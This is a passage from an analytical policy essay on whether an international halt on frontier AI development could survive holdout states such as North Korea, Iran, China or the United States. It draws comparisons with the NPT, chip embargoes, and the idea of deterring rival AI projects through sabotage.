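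After four years of export controls, China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI chips, yet Finke puts its models only about seven months behind America's. The controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power more than the abilities of their best models. That may be enough for a country trying to stay ahead, but a halt needs much tighter control. Under the draft, a thousand chips matter, and smugglers have probably taken more than 500 times that many into China. But China would be enforcing the halt. Selling smuggled chips is legal there now, and making it a crime would close the largest black market.

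### What North Korea and Iran have

North Korea showed what seems to be its first AI chatbot at an exhibition in November 2026. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English, according to an analysis by the website 38 North (Dunya News, *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition*, 2026). It bars social and political questions and holds users "fully responsible" for the consequences (Morales, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, 2026). A chatbot like this is weak evidence that North Korea can train large models, since a developer with a few chips could adapt a foreign one. State media also announced a torpedo with AI guidance in October but released no images (Sokolin, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*, 2026).

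North Korea's hackers are getting more out of AI built by others. Google found that a group with suspected North Korean links had used AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*).

Iran has more researchers than North Korea. Its universities publish a good deal of AI research, and the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. American sanctions bar Iran from buying advanced chips legally, but there is no reliable public count of the chips in either country.

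North Korea could afford a thousand H100 chips. The cryptocurrency it stole in 2025 would buy more than 30,000, even at twice that year's normal price. Running that many would take about 45 megawatts of steady electricity, which the country is short of. It would also need a seller willing to take the risk.

North Korea and Iran can already use capable models without training their own. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and China's DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight models, and according to Scher and colleagues' figures, each took four to five times as much computation to train as the draft would allow. The OpenAI model runs on a single high-end chip. Both countries would therefore start outside the agreement with models that members could no longer lawfully build from scratch. An embargo could not take these models away, though it could limit how many copies the two countries ran and what they built next.

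### The case for tolerating small holdouts

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker" if the members control the chips. A country with few chips cannot train a frontier model in a reasonable time or run existing ones cheaply. It could look for better algorithms instead, but the team thinks it would need many years to make up the difference that way.

This argument is persuasive for small countries. If a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a thousand times the draft's limit, a thousand H100s would need 79 years to train it. If algorithms kept improving threefold every year, five years of progress would cut that to about four months. But past improvements came mostly from well-equipped laboratories that the agreement would shut down or restrict, and a poor country working alone would probably make much less progress.

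The team would tolerate a country staying outside the agreement, but not a superintelligence project there. The NPT's members ended up tolerating both India's refusal to join and the bomb it then built.

The first problem with this argument is that holdouts can find patrons. China bought North Korea's coal, and Russia now supplies the country with oil. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights after finding it in violation, but Russia blocked tougher measures at the UN Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). A patron could do more harm with a smaller shipment of AI chips. A thousand H100s come in about 125 servers, which together weigh less than one lorry-load, and satellite searches for tankers and coal barges would miss them.

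Sokolin (2026) reported in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* that the two countries had agreed to expand their exchanges in AI. The deal is between education officials, and no chips are known to have changed hands, but it suggests that North Korea would look to Russia for help. If Russia joined an AI agreement, the agreement's rules against assistance would apply to it. If Russia stayed outside, members could also stop selling it advanced chips, which it cannot make itself, but they could not recover those it already owned.

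Enforcers that quit are a greater danger than holdouts. Wasil cites the American exit from the Iran deal as proof that a great power can undo an agreement by changing its mind. Denying chips to holdouts would require the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands to keep cooperating for as long as the halt lasted. American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times in two years.

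### Is one success too many?

Defenders of the NPT usually argue that things could have been much worse. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, as Robichaud recalls in Asterisk, and today there are nine. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues expect, a similar record with AI would be a catastrophe.

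The NPT's record gives a rough idea of how much better an AI agreement would have to be. Four countries have built their first bomb since the treaty came into force in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is one every 14 years. If such failures happen at random, on average once every *m* years, the chance of getting through *T* years without one is

e^(−*T*/*m*).

Wasil suggests that an AI agreement should aim to buy time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, and should not try to last for ever. The chances of reaching those dates without a failure are:

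| Average time between failures | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years, as under the NPT | 49% | 12% | 3% |
| 50 years | 82% | 55% | 37% |
| 140 years | 93% | 81% | 70% |

An AI agreement would need to be about ten times as reliable as the NPT to have a four-in-five chance of holding for 30 years. This is a yardstick, not a forecast. Superintelligence is probably much harder to build than a nuclear bomb, which the United States first made in 1945. Three of the four countries were outside the treaty when they built their bombs, and no new country has built one since 2006.

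The comparison could also make AI agreements look more workable than they are. Robichaud thinks the NPT worked mainly because most governments decided they did not want the bomb, and he expects that a patient, careful cheater would probably succeed. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its own people has an even better reason for restraint. But an AI holdout would most likely be a government that did not believe this or thought it could keep control, so inspectors and chip limits would have to stop it without relying on its fear of superintelligence.

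A leaky agreement can be worth having even if one success is too many. If researchers needed ten years to make superintelligence safe, an agreement no better than the NPT would have about an even chance of giving them that long. A halt by the United States alone would give them far less time.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats more than on membership in an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the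 data centres. Expecting sabotage should deter a state from trying.

The threat of sabotage would apply to holdouts and members alike, because a state cannot escape it by refusing to sign an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to settle in advance how such a conflict would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states.

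Critics reply that Cold War deterrence worked because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes afterwards. Sabotage of an AI project has to happen before the project succeeds, based on intelligence about work whose purpose may be unclear. A large training run for a medical model looks much like one for a weapon. In 2025 American and Israeli agencies agreed on what they were looking for in Iran but still disagreed about how soon it could have a bomb.

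They also doubt that sabotage would be reliable. Iran recovered from Stuxnet within months. Bombing a rival's data centres would be an act of war, so a nuclear-armed rival might not believe the threat. If it did, it would have good reason to hide its chips, spread them out and finish quickly.

Supporters answer that even an uncertain threat is enough if it makes an enormously expensive project look like a bad investment, and that nobody can move a data centre the size of a small town under a mountain. This is a fair answer for the largest projects today, but it gets weaker as the computation needed for a given ability falls, because smaller projects are easier to hide.

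The critics could put more weight on the fact that inspectors have not been able to account for some 440 kilograms of Iran's uranium since the strikes of June 2025. Attackers who struck a data centre might have no way to tell whether a copy of the model had survived, and a copy is far easier to carry away than uranium. Israel's raid on Syria's reactor worked partly because the reactor had not yet started operating. By the same reasoning, the best time to destroy a data centre is before it has trained anything, but that is also when the attacker has the weakest evidence of what it was for.

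### Does restraint help the reckless?

Another argument is that holdouts make restraint self-defeating, because the forbidden AI would be built anyway, by the least careful developer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that an agreement with too few members would have this effect. It adds that companies would lobby against joining, since competitors outside the agreement could make large profits without paying for the damage if things went wrong.

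The argument is strong against a halt by the United States alone, because China is seven months behind. It is weaker against a halt by both countries, because all the others together have less than a fifth of the computing power and could not easily buy more.

The argument also assumes that a careful developer would be much safer than a reckless one. Scher and colleagues disagree because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so even a careful company would lose control of it. A government that agreed with them would gain nothing by building one first, and its best response to an outsider catching up would be to stop the outsider. Governments would be more tempted to race if they trusted their own companies.

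People made a similar prediction about nuclear weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Few did, and no member has left the NPT because North Korea built a bomb. Even South Korea has stayed, although most of its people say they want their own nuclear weapons. It could stay because American protection gave it another way to deter the North, and because its promise not to build nuclear weapons was still worth keeping when its neighbour had sixty warheads.

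AI agreements have no obvious equivalent of American protection. A member that saw an outsider pulling ahead would want proof that the other members could stop it. The MIRI team concedes that without such proof, members that still have chips might abandon the agreement and join the race. Leaving out the exit clause would not prevent this. Finke notes that general treaty law sometimes lets a state withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances, and gives an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members as a likely case. Each departure would also release more chips into unmonitored use, giving the remaining members even more reason to leave. By contrast, when North Korea left the NPT, the other members lost no nuclear material of their own.

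### When the holdout is a great power

Denying chips works on countries that cannot make them. Huawei's 2026 production alone, running at the useful speed an H100 typically reaches, could complete a training run at the draft's limit in about 47 minutes. Huawei's software is worse, so the run would take longer, but no embargo could keep China below that limit if it stayed outside the agreement. The United States would be even harder to contain if it stayed out, because it has 72% of recent computing power and the company that designs most of the chips.

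Nor could other states safely force either country to stop. Both have nuclear weapons, and sanctions on either would badly hurt whoever imposed them. Four years of American chip controls have cost China a good deal of computing power without persuading it to stop building frontier models. (Stopping was never their stated aim, and China would have refused a demand like that from a rival which was itself racing ahead.)

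The NPT let the great powers keep their nuclear weapons. Even so, China and France stayed out until 1992, and the treaty survived more than twenty years without them. Both already had the bomb, other nuclear powers could deter them from using it, and their absence did not stop Japan or West Germany from keeping their promises not to build one. The AI draft cannot make the same concession, because exempting either China or the United States would give the other a strong reason to leave.

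So if either country refuses, the draft as written does not work. The members could still adopt weaker rules, such as warning each other before large training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in the 1970s while remaining enemies, because each could see that the other was complying and neither gained by cheating alone. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing would need the same two conditions, and the threat of sabotage could play only a secondary role. Russia falls in between because it has a large nuclear arsenal but no advanced chip industry. Other countries could not safely bomb its data centres, but they could stop supplying them with chips.

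### Which danger is the agreement for?

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft mainly to prevent human extinction, but they list other dangers that might lead a government to support a halt. Holdouts matter much more for some of these dangers than for others.

| Danger | A small holdout | A great-power holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of a superintelligence | Fatal if it succeeds, but it has few chips | Fatal if it succeeds, and success is much more likely |
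| Upsetting the military balance between great powers | Matters little | Defeats the agreement |
| Misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Serious, even with existing models | Serious, though retaliation may deter the government |
| Surveillance and repression | Harms mainly its own people | Harms many more people and may spread through exports |
| Sudden loss of jobs | Members can block its AI services | Hard to block without a trade war |

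A government worried mainly about the military balance could accept an agreement that, like the NPT, failed to stop a few countries. North Korea with a few thousand chips would be one more minor threat to deter, and the United States and China could keep to their agreement without North Korea. A government that feared human extinction would have to stop every serious attempt to build dangerous AI, and would be much more willing to use force against a small country. These two governments might sign the same text and then disagree the first time anyone proposed bombing a data centre.

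The size of the risk also matters. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. But a government that accepted that estimate might reasonably refuse to start a war over a suspicious building, since a war with a nuclear-armed state could carry a comparable risk.

Misuse is the danger that limits on training do least to prevent. A criminal group or a North Korean hacker needs only a good enough model, and open-weight models may already be good enough. The holdout that adds most to this danger might be a friendly, law-abiding country whose companies kept publishing better open-weight models. It would threaten nobody and have no secret programme to sabotage, but people in every member state could download those models.
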